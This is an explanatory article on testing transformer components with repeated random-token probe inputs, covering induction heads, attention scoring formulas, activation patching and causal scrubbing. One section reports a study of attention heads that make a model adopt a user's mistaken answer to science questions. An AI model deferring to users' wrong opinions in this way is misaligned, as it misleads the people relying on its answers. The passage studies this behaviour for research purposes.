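# Testing what language model components respond to with repeated, alternating and structured input sequences

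## What a probe input is and how a transformer processes it

A probe input is an artificial sequence that researchers feed to a language model to find out what a part of the model responds to. It may be a block of random words given twice, one word repeated several hundred times, or two alternating words. Researchers record the activity inside the network while it processes the sequence and look for parts whose activity follows the sequence's pattern. They are usually less interested in the text the model outputs. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations a trained network performs. It requires access to the network's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models with public weights, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, and from small transformers that researchers trained for the purpose.

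### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. Text is split without regard to meaning, so "Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while the same name at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". The basic training task is next-token prediction, which means assigning every vocabulary entry a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. The model does this at each position, so six tokens yield six predictions.

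Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much of the vocabulary for describing their internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study by the AI company Anthropic. Each token enters the network as a vector, called its embedding, which is the start of the residual stream at that position. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one number for each vocabulary entry, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

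Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both write to the stream. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while MLP layers work on one position at a time and consist of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Its response to a probe input is therefore a single number per position. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers instead measure learned features, which are directions in the network's activity found by a second, separately trained network. "Component" here means an attention head, a neuron or a learned feature.

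Researchers have studied attention heads far more than neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but the models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had none, which they called a major weakness of their work.

A head does two separable jobs. Its query-key part determines where the head attends. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. One matrix, Q, turns xᵢ into a query, and another, K, turns the stream at each position j, up to and including i, into a key. The score for the pair is

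score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax then converts the scores for position i into weights Aᵢⱼ, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The output-value part determines what the head writes, using two further matrices, V and O:

output(i) = O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

The weights A are the only link between the two formulas. A head may therefore attend to the expected place but write nothing useful for the prediction, or have output-value matrices well suited to copying but attend somewhere unhelpful. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two parts separately with a thought experiment in which they run an attention-only model once, save all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. The logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

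### Reading an attention pattern

The weights Aᵢⱼ for a whole sequence form a square table, the attention pattern. Take the six tokens A B C A B C, where each letter stands for some arbitrary token. Each row of the pattern belongs to the position that attends, each column to a position it can attend to. Everything to the right of the diagonal is empty, because the model has no access to later tokens. Row 5, for instance, belongs to the second B and spreads a total weight of 1 over positions 1 to 5. With invented numbers, it might look like this in three different heads:

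| Head | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (C) | 4 (A) | 5 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Head matching identical tokens | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Induction head | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The previous-token head puts its weight on position 4, directly before the current one. Over the full table, its high weights form a line just below the diagonal. The head that matches identical tokens, usually called a duplicate-token head, puts its weight on the earlier B, and its high weights in rows 4 to 6 form a stripe three places below the diagonal. An induction head, which depends on a previous-token head or a similar helper in an earlier layer, attends to the C that followed the earlier B.

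Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, describe how the matching works in an idealised two-layer model whose residual stream contains both a token embedding and a position embedding, a vector that encodes the token's position. The previous-token head compares position embeddings, so its query matches the key at position i − 1 whatever token is there. The duplicate-token head compares token embeddings and ignores position. In A B C A B C, however, the earlier copy of a repeated token is always exactly three places back. A head that attended three places back regardless of content would therefore produce the same stripe as the duplicate-token head, and this pattern alone cannot distinguish the two.

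Real patterns are also less tidy than the table. The previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model gave some weight to the current token and the one two places back. A bigger problem is that each row must add up to 1, so a head's weight has to go somewhere even when there is nothing to match, often to a default position such as the start of the sequence. Li and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small, where a strong induction head attended mostly to the beginning-of-sequence token throughout the first copy of a repeated block. The vector that a head moves from such a position tends to be small, so a bright column in a raw attention pattern may represent almost no movement of information. This is why Elhage and colleagues plotted each weight multiplied by the length of the corresponding vector.

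### Why the tokens are random

In ordinary text, a model can predict the next token correctly in many ways. After "Barack", it can predict "Obama" from training statistics alone, without using the rest of the context. It can also copy a token from the context without finding an earlier use of the current one. In one of the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be largely devoted to a crude form of copying, in which they attended back to tokens that could plausibly come next and raised their probability. Some handled the split name from earlier by attending from "R" back to the whole-word token " Ralph" and raising the probability of "alph". These heads relied on learned facts about which fragments belong to which words, and a one-layer model has no induction heads. On a page of a novel, though, their behavior looks very much like that of a head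 that has found an earlier use of the current token and copied what followed.

Random tokens remove those routes. Elhage and colleagues first looked at their supposed induction heads on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the heads often attended to earlier instances of the token that came next, for example inside the names "Dursley" and "Potters". They did not think one famous paragraph could show much about the heads in general, so they sampled tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and gave the model the resulting sequence three times. The heads still attended where the hypothesis predicted. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, expressly to exclude heads that merely copy whatever might plausibly fit next.

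Li and colleagues use the example of the words "light cat table water" given twice. On the first pass, nothing in the context favours "table" after "cat". At the second "cat", "table" is a good prediction because it followed "cat" the first time. Grammar, meaning and learned word pairs contribute almost nothing, which leaves the relations between positions, namely which tokens are the same, which differ, their order and how far apart they are. A researcher can then change one relation and leave others alone, for instance by shuffling the second copy, which keeps the tokens but changes their order.

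The drawback is that such inputs are rare in the model's training data. Elhage and colleagues call their random sequences "totally off distribution" and count it as a strength of induction heads that the heads still work on such input. Other components may be less robust. A neuron that doesn't activate on random tokens may need a grammatical sentence to activate, and one that does may be responding to how unusual the input is.

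*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) offers tentative evidence that strange input can disturb a component. GPT-2 small has a head in its first layer that attends from the second mention of a name to the first, which helps the model complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the embedding of the repeated name, this attention largely disappeared, and the head then measured as harmful to the task. Such noise is a more extreme change than a random sequence, because the noisy vector corresponds to no token, whereas a probe input consists of real tokens in an improbable order. The result therefore does not show how badly random tokens distort a model, but it is a reason not to assume that components work as usual on them.

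### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest finding to obtain is that a component responds to the input, such as when a head attends to the predicted position or a neuron fires at each repetition. This is a correlation between the input and an internal quantity, and it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that quantity. It can also hide a component's importance. For example, a previous-token head looks trivial from its attention pattern alone, but it matters because induction heads rely on what it writes.

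Showing that a component writes something relevant to the output is stronger evidence. The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can multiply the vector that one head or neuron adds by the unembedding to find how much it raises or lowers each logit, up to a rescaling step called layer normalisation. In the sequence A B C A B, for example, a head that raises the logit of C at the second B helps predict the correct continuation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends measuring such effects as the difference between the logits of a correct and an incorrect answer. Probabilities are a poor unit because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Multiplying by the unembedding captures only a component's direct contribution, so it misses how a previous-token head contributes to induction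 through a later head.

The remaining kind of evidence is causal. The researcher removes or replaces a component's output during a run and observes whether the model's behaviour changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. A later layer that always receives a sizeable vector from a head may malfunction without it, whatever information the vector carried. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which removes what is specific to the current input and keeps what the component usually contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled.

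Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a run on a different input. Zhang and Nanda illustrate it with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt, and finally runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's output replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer.

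Probe inputs suit patching because swapping one random token for another gives a second sequence that is just as random as the first. Suppose the clean sequence is A B C A B, where the expected next token is C, and the corrupted sequence is A B D A B, where it is D. Patching an induction head's output at the last position from the clean run into the corrupted run should move the prediction from D to C. Patching the previous-token head should have no effect, even though the induction head depends on it, because at position 3 it writes that the previous token was B, which is true in both sequences. To detect this head, the corruption must change the first B. Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs, so the choice of corrupted sequence determines which components the experiment can find.

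Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither implies the other. If two components must both work, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough on its own, corrupting just one has no visible effect.

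That last situation occurs in real models, where backup heads that normally contribute little to a task can take over when an ablation disables the usual ones. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only about 30% of what the component had been adding. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. The method of corruption can also change the result. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of patching groups of MLP layers was two to five times higher when they corrupted the prompt with noise than when they swapped in a similar name.

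Causal evidence is also the scarcest kind for large models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They rated their evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as the context grows, as strong and causal for small models. They rated it as medium for large models, where it rested on correlations and on what they knew of the mechanism.

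## How to build a sequence and score the response

The standard test for an induction head uses a repeated-block sequence. A researcher draws a block of random tokens, feeds the model two or more copies of it, and measures how much each head attends to the positions where an induction head should attend. Most versions of the test derive from the one Olsson and colleagues published, but later researchers have changed the block length, the number of copies and the pool of tokens, and some of these changes affect the scores.

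The later studies use the test for different purposes. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the definitions and algorithms of Olsson and colleagues to look for induction heads in OPT-66B, an open-weight model with 4,608 attention heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studies SpiritLM, a version of the text model Llama-2-7B further trained on speech. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) scores heads in four open-weight models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identifies heads that lead a model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and checks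 whether they are just induction heads.

| Recipe | Block length | Copies | Pool of tokens | Start token | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | Most and least common tokens excluded | Yes | 10 |
| Pouw and colleagues | 50, all different | 4 | Top and bottom 4% by frequency excluded | None mentioned | 25 |
| Li, Sen and colleagues | 50 | 2 | Token IDs from 100 upwards | No | 1 described |
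| Chen and colleagues | 50 | 2 | Middle of the vocabulary | Yes | 30 |

### Choosing the tokens

Very common tokens can bring back the learned statistics that random tokens should remove. After "of", for example, a model may predict "the" regardless of what the block contains. Very rare tokens may have appeared too seldom in training for the model to learn usable embeddings, which leaves a head that compares tokens with little to compare. A vocabulary also contains reserved entries, such as the marker for the start of a document, which a model may treat differently from text. Published exclusions differ in which of these tokens they remove. Starting at token ID 100, as Li, Sen and colleagues do, avoids reserved entries but leaves rare tokens in the pool.

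SpiritLM processes both text and speech tokens, so it allows a direct test of how much the token pool matters. Its text tokens are fragments of words, and each speech token stands for 25 milliseconds of audio. Pouw and colleagues built blocks of 50 text tokens, 50 speech tokens, or 25 of each in random order. Scores were distributed similarly across heads for all three kinds of block, but their strength varied. A fixed cut-off could therefore yield different numbers of induction heads in the same network, depending only on which tokens the researcher sampled. The original Llama-2-7B generally scored higher than SpiritLM. The speech training may have weakened induction, but Pouw and colleagues say this needs checking.

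They also scored the heads on real prompts, in which a sentence appears as text and then as speech. They averaged each head's scores separately over repeated text tokens and repeated speech tokens, and took the 50 highest-scoring heads for each. Only 25 heads were on both lists, so the kind of token can affect which heads rank highest as well as how high they score. However, the prompts do not isolate the effect of vocabulary, because text and speech occupy different parts of the prompt and their tokens recur at different distances.

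Another choice is whether a token may occur twice within the block. Suppose the block is A B C A D. When the second copy begins with A, the context contains two earlier As, one followed by B and one by D. An induction head may divide its attention between B and D, but if the score counts only B, the weight on D counts as a miss. Pouw and colleagues avoid this by requiring 50 different tokens.

If tokens are drawn independently, the chance of a repeat within a block depends on the block length and the vocabulary size. A block of 50 tokens contains 1,225 pairs, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 only about one block in 40 contains a repeat. A block of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs, about ten of which match on average. With a vocabulary of only 500, even a 50-token block has between two and three matching pairs on average.

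### Length, copies and boundaries

Short blocks make it hard to tell one kind of head from another. In A B A B, the token that followed the first A is also the token immediately before the second A, so every previous-token head would score as an induction head. In a longer block these positions are different, and a head that spreads its attention evenly puts less weight on any one of them. But longer blocks use more of the model's context. Two copies of a 1,000-token block would take 2,000 of OPT-66B's 2,048 positions, leaving no room for a third.

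Block length also determines how far back the head must attend. In two copies of a 50-token block, the correct position is always 49 tokens back, so the test cannot detect heads that work only over shorter distances, and a head that always attends 49 tokens back would get a perfect score. Four copies of a 25-token block test distances of 24, 49 and 74 tokens.

However, extra copies make the score harder to define. By the fourth copy, each token has occurred three times before, so an induction head has three equally good places to attend. Olsson and colleagues describe their score as the average of all the relevant entries in the attention pattern. Taken literally, this would give even a perfect induction head only about 0.5 with four copies. Each token of the block has one, two and then three correct positions in the second, third and fourth copies, which makes six entries, but the weights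 in its three rows of the attention pattern add up to only 3. Pouw and colleagues instead divide by the number of attending tokens, which is 150 for three scored copies of 50 tokens. If the sum includes every earlier copy, the same head scores 1. A score of 0.4 could therefore mean quite different things under the two rules, although they give the same score when there are only two copies.

Olsson and colleagues warn that some heads that match repeated tokens in real data score anomalously low on test sequences without a start token, the usual default position for attention. They included a start token when measuring attention but mistakenly omitted it when measuring copying. The input that Li, Sen and colleagues describe is exactly 100 tokens long, made of two copies of a 50-token sequence, so it has no start token either. Their scores may be too low for some heads.

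None of these recipes puts a separator, such as a line break, between copies. Adding one shifts the second copy by one position, so a researcher who does not adjust the scoring formula will measure attention to the wrong token. A separator after every copy also becomes a repeated token itself. In the SpiritLM study's real prompts, markers recur between the stretches of text and speech. The scoring rule there covers any token that has occurred before, so part of a head's score may come from matching the markers unless the researchers excluded them.

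Averaging over several sequences reduces the influence of particular tokens. Pouw and colleagues use 25 random sequences and say that previous work used five, although Olsson and colleagues report averaging over ten. A single 50-token block gives 49 measurements per head, but they all come from the same 50 tokens. That may be enough to recognise a head with a score of 0.8, but a head near the cut-off could score above it on one random block and below it on another.

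### The scores

Suppose the sequence consists of a block of N different tokens given twice, with positions numbered from 1 to 2N, and let a(i, j) be the weight with which a head attends from position i to position j. The induction score is

I = (1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

The token at position i appeared earlier at i − N, and the token that followed it there is at i − N + 1. The sum leaves out the last position, 2N, because the token that followed its earlier occurrence is the first token of the second copy, which comes next only because the researcher joined the two copies. A start token shifts every position by one without changing the distances. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

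Two related scores use other positions in the same table. The same-token score, which identifies duplicate-token heads, is the average attention to the earlier occurrence itself:

S = (1/N) Σ a(i, i − N), for i from N + 1 to 2N

The previous-token score is the average attention to the position just before the current one:

P = (1/(2N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to 2N

Olsson and colleagues compute their previous-token score on an example from the training data instead of a random sequence. The score therefore measures how much a head attends to the previous token in ordinary text, and the head may behave differently on random tokens.

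Their account of the induction score wrongly defines an induction head as one that attends to earlier tokens "that were followed by" the current token. In A B C A B, the token followed by B is A, but an induction head at the second B should attend to C. This contradicts the next sentence of the definition, in which the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, which is C. The paper's change log shows that the original text had the correct wording, "were preceded by the current token", until a revision in September 2022 replaced it. In a replication note published with the paper and in the formulas in the three 2026 studies, the head also attends to the token after the earlier occurrence. The induction score should therefore measure attention to the token that follows the earlier occurrence of the current token.

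Copying requires a separate score because a head's attention does not determine what it writes. Olsson and colleagues use a single block of 25 random tokens. They take the head's direct effect on each logit, subtract the average effect, and set negative values to zero. If r(u) is the remaining increase for token u and t is the token the head attends to, the score is based on

r(t) / Σ r(u), where the sum covers the tokens in the sample

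and they rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

Chen and colleagues measure something different under the same name. They use the repeated-block sequence and take the head's direct contribution, ℓ, to the logit of the correct next token. They then compare it with the head's contributions to 512 random tokens that do not appear in the sequence:

z = (ℓ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the 512 contributions and σ is their standard deviation. A head that always attends to the previous token and raises that token's probability could get a high copying score by Olsson and colleagues' measure, because it copies whatever it attends to. Its z-score would probably be low, because it raises the probability of the wrong token. The copying score mostly describes the head's output-value part, while the z-score also depends on where the head attends.

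Olsson and colleagues found that their induction and copying scores correlated well with measures based on the weight matrices. For the induction measure, they also used an example text to find how strongly each earlier head attends to the previous token. The correlation is reassuring, but they tested it only in small attention-only models.

### A worked example

Take the block A B C D given twice, so that N = 4. With invented numbers, the rows for the second copy might look like this:

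| Attending position | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (C) | 4 (D) | 5 (A) | 6 (B) | 7 (C) | 8 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (A) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| 6 (B) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | – | – |
| 7 (C) | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| 8 (D) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The induction score is the average of the entries three places back in rows 5, 6 and 7, which is (0.70 + 0.75 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.70. The same-token score uses the entries four places back and is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.07 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.08. The previous-token score, calculated from the second copy alone, is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.07) / 4 = 0.07. The head clearly attends like an induction head, but we can't tell from the table whether it copies.

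The score depends on which attention weights are averaged. If a programmer followed the mistaken wording and measured attention to the token before the earlier occurrence, only rows 6, 7 and 8 would have such a token, and the score would be (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.06. Including the last row, where the follower at position 5 gets 0.15, would lower the induction score from 0.70 to 0.56. In a 50-token block, including the last row could change the score by at most 0.02.

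A score also needs a baseline. A head that attends uniformly gives each available position a weight of 1/i, so its induction score is the average of 1/i over the scored rows. For N = 50, this is

I = (1/49) × (1/51 + 1/52 + … + 1/99) ≈ 0.014

A head that attends uniformly scores about 0.028 on two copies of a 25-token block and 0.17 on the four-token example. A cut-off of 0.1 is about seven times the uniform level when N = 50, but a head with no preference would pass it when N = 4. Chen and colleagues give the score's null value as zero, which is close enough for 50-token blocks but would be badly wrong for very short ones.

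Pouw and colleagues use real prompts, where tokens recur irregularly and no simple formula gives the baseline, so they measure it. They record each attention weight on the follower and the weight on a randomly chosen earlier token. This comparison helps identify heads that attend widely to the context without matching anything.

### From a score to a label

Researchers often want a list of induction heads, so they have to choose a cut-off score. Olsson and colleagues report that scores form a continuum, although a clear subset of heads scores well above chance. They also found that the distribution of scores was sharper in small models than in full-size ones, so the choice of cut-off probably matters more in full-size models, which researchers most want to understand.

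Some researchers use a fixed threshold, such as 0.3, and others look for a bend in the ranking. Li, Sen and colleagues combine the two. They sort the heads from highest to lowest score and draw a straight line between the ends of the resulting curve. The elbow is the rank at which the curve is farthest from this line, and they search for it only among the top 20% of heads. The number of heads they label is

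K = max(min(K_elbow, K_0.1), K_0.3)

where K_elbow is the elbow's rank, and K_0.1 and K_0.3 are the numbers of heads scoring above 0.1 and 0.3. In words, they cut at the elbow, drop any head that scores below 0.1, and keep every head above 0.3 even if it comes after the elbow.

The number of heads this rule labels can change sharply without any head's score crossing a threshold. Suppose 30 heads score above 0.1 and 12 score above 0.3. The rule labels 30 heads if the elbow is at rank 40, but only 12 if slightly different scores move the elbow to rank 10.

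Something similar may have happened in the study itself. For versions of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on six datasets, Li, Sen and colleagues report 49, 52, 53, 58 and 61 induction heads on five of them and only 15 on the sixth, the question-answering dataset SQuAD. The highest count comes from CoQA, which is also a question-answering dataset. Training on SQuAD may have weakened many heads, but a shift of the elbow could also produce the low count, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which happened.

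The cut-off also affects the paper's conclusions from the labels. The paper compares the induction heads with the heads that matter most for each task, and gives the overlap as a percentage of all the heads in either group. For Llama-2-7B, the overlap is similar on SQuAD (3.70%) and CoQA (4.34%), but the group sizes imply that about 10 of the 15 induction heads mattered on SQuAD, against about 12 of the 61 on CoQA. If the shorter list contains only the strongest induction heads, it is not surprising that a larger share of them matter.

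Relative cut-offs have a different weakness, because some heads will pass them in any model. Choosing the top 50 heads in SpiritLM would give 50 induction heads even if none of them matched tokens well. Chen and colleagues use a stricter test, counting a head as an induction head only if it is above the 95th percentile on both the induction score and the copying score. About 51 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass each cut-off by construction, and seven pass both. If the two scores were unrelated, about two or three heads would pass both by chance.

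It makes sense to require both because a high copying score alone does not single out induction heads. In OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues found only a small set of heads with high induction scores and a larger number with high copying scores.

The seven heads are less than 1% of the larger model's total, whereas the elbow rule labels 24 to 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, about one in six. Because the rules differ as well as the models, these percentages do not show that induction heads are rarer in the larger model. A list of heads is easier to interpret when the researcher also publishes the full distribution of scores and shows how the list changes with the cut-off.

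### Using the scores to rule out an explanation

Chen and colleagues needed the scores because induction heads were an obvious possible explanation for their results. They used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own. They added a user's mistaken opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and kept the questions on which the model switched to the user's answer. In both conditions, the prompt ended with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (". An induction head would attend to the B that followed the same words in the user's message and copy it. The model could therefore appear to defer to the user when it was only completing a repeated phrase.

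Activation patching identified ten heads in the first 17 of the model's 32 layers that had the largest effect on whether the model adopted the user's answer. None of these opinion heads was among the seven induction heads. This is weak evidence, because there are so few induction heads that ten heads picked at random would include none of them about 93% of the time. The opinion heads' copying scores, which were all close to zero, are stronger evidence.

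The copying score measures only what a head adds directly to the logits. Chen and colleagues argue that the opinion heads write a signal that later layers turn into an answer. Such heads would get a low copying score even if they were passing on the letter from the user's message. The low scores are evidence that the opinion heads aren't standard induction heads, which directly raise the probability of the copied token, but they don't rule out a less direct form of copying.

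Changing the prompt provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues replaced the letter in the user's opinion with a description that shared no content words with the answer, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. The model could no longer copy an answer token from the opinion, yet eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same as before, and the early heads' effects in the two versions correlated at 0.86.

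## Repeated blocks of random tokens and the induction mechanism

The induction and copying scores don't show how a head finds the right position. For very small models, researchers have worked this out from the weights, and their explanation involves two heads in different layers. It is less clear how well their explanation describes a head in a larger model that merely gets high scores.

### One prediction, step by step

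A repeated-block sequence might begin with the tokens A B C D A. At position 5 the model should predict B next, because B followed A the first time. Elhage and colleagues traced how a two-layer attention-only model does this.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from position 2 to position 1. It then writes a vector into the residual stream at position 2 that encodes "the previous token was A". It does the same at the later positions, so position 3 receives a mark for B, position 4 a mark for C and position 5 a mark for D. The marks use different directions in the stream from the ordinary token embeddings. Position 2 therefore holds two separate pieces of information: B as its own token and A as the one before. If e(A) and e(B) are the embeddings and P is the previous-token head's output-value matrix, the stream at position 2 is roughly

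x₂ ≈ e(B) + P e(A)

In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 builds its query from the embedding of A, and its key matrix reads the marks. The score for position 2 is then roughly

score(5, 2) ≈ (Q e(A)) · (K P e(A)) / √d

For position 3 the last term contains e(B) instead, and for position 4 it contains e(C). Training has adjusted the matrices so that the product is large when the two tokens are the same and small when they differ, so the head attends to position 2. It does not attend to the A at position 1, because nothing marks that position as coming after an A. Researchers call this key composition, since the later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output.

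Finally, the induction head's output-value part reads the embedding of B at position 2 and adds a vector at position 5 that raises the logit of B. Olsson and colleagues point out that B's identity has almost no effect on where the head attends, although it determines what the head writes. This is why the circuit works for pairs of tokens the model has never seen together. If the next token is B, the model predicts C by the same steps, and so on through the block.

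How sharply the head attends to the matching position depends on how far that position's score exceeds the others and on the length of the sequence. Suppose the matching position scores 3 higher than every other position. The softmax then gives it a weight of 0.83 with five positions in total, but only 0.17 with 100. The same head could therefore look strong on a short block and weak on a long one.

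### Why one layer has difficulty

In a one-layer model, the key at position 2 comes only from the embedding of B and perhaps some information about position, so it doesn't show that A came before. A head at the second A can match the first A, but it would then copy A instead of B. It can also attend from A to B if the model learned in training that B tends to follow A, but this doesn't work for random tokens.

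Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key just before it:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. When s is close to 0, the key at B is almost entirely the key of A, and a single head can do what otherwise takes two. One-layer models with this change showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier in training.

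The limit applies to models of ordinary width. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites theoretical work in which a single layer can perform induction, but only if the residual stream is exponentially wider.

### Two definitions of an induction head

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads by their mechanism, as heads that work together with a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues instead defined them by behaviour, as any heads that attend to the right token and raise its logit on repeated random tokens. They did so partly because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that readers often mix up the two definitions, assuming that a head in a large model uses the two-head circuit because it scores highly for the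 behaviour. The circuit does produce this behaviour, but heads can also show it without using the circuit.

One reason is that other circuits produce the same result. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of an alternative they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position embedding. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The earlier head supplies information to the query instead of the key, and no previous-token head is necessary. On repeated random tokens, both circuits give the same attention pattern and the same prediction.

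Another reason is that repeated random tokens contain few useful patterns besides the repetition. The essay suggests that some heads may process ordinary text in complicated ways and fall back on induction when repetition is all they can use. Olsson and colleagues found a possible example in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head had an induction score of 0.85, but on a sentence given in English, French and German it attended to the words that should come next in the translation, even where the word order differed. This behaviour could not have been predicted from the induction score. The head's copying score was only 0.20, and the researchers guess that later layers process its output further.

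Heads with low induction scores may also use distant context. In the discussion under *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a researcher describes an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant context of individual heads with unrelated text. This clearly worsened the model's predictions for some heads with low induction scores. It is not clear whether those heads perform a form of induction that random tokens don't trigger, or something else.

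### Testing the two-head account

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes a more direct test of the mechanism in a note printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood found induction heads reliably in two-layer attention-only models, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. The researchers replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and compared the loss, the model's average prediction error, with the loss after removing the head altogether. The share of the loss difference that the idealised version recovers is

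(loss without the head − loss with idealised attention) / (loss without the head − original loss)

For the previous-token head, attending exactly one position back recovered 99% of the difference. The rule for the induction head was to attend to the first token of the sequence and to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current one. This recovered about 65%. Allowing the head to match two tokens as well, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered a further 10% and left about a quarter unexplained.

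Longer matches help when the current token was followed by different tokens earlier in the sequence. In A B C X B D A B, the first B is followed by C and the second by D. A head that matches only B can't distinguish between these two positions, while a head that matches A B selects C. In the standard probe input, all the tokens in the repeated block are different, so both rules lead to the same position. A high induction score therefore doesn't show how many tokens a head matches.

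Redwood later applied a stricter test, called causal scrubbing, to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. In this test, researchers list the paths through the network that matter according to an explanation, then feed activations from an unrelated text into all the other paths. If the explanation is complete, the model's predictions should not get worse. Redwood used web text and measured the loss after tokens where induction tends to help, on a scale where 0% is the loss when the induction heads receive only unrelated text and 100% is the original loss.

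In the simple account, the induction head's values and queries come only from token embeddings, and its keys come only from a head that reads exactly one position back. Imposing the restriction on values alone recovered 90% of the loss, on queries alone 51%, and on keys alone 79%. Imposing all three together recovered only 35%. The researchers then relaxed the account step by step.

| What the induction heads may use | Loss recovered |
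|---|---|
| Token embeddings and an exact previous-token head | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of the other first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 76% |
| Plus first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token | 86% |
| Plus some exceptions in the previous-token head's behaviour | 89% |

The largest gain came from adding the average effect of the other first-layer heads. Many of these heads attend partly to the current token, and some may also attend to the previous one, so they change a token's representation consistently. The induction heads have probably learned to read this changed representation, so the bare embedding is a poor substitute for it. On text, the previous-token head did not always attend to the immediately preceding token. When the tokenizer split the apostrophe in "I've" into two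 tokens, the head attended from "ve" back to "I".

The 35% is consistent with the earlier 65% because the two experiments restrict different things. Scherlis and his colleagues replaced only the attention pattern, while causal scrubbing restricts all the inputs to the head's queries, keys and values. *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes the two-head circuit as probably the best short description of these heads, but leaves open whether it is "mostly true but missing details" or only a small part of what they do. The refinements favour the first reading for this model, because they mostly concern how the network represents the current token and those just before it, and none replaces the matching step.

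### Induction heads and name movers in GPT-2 small

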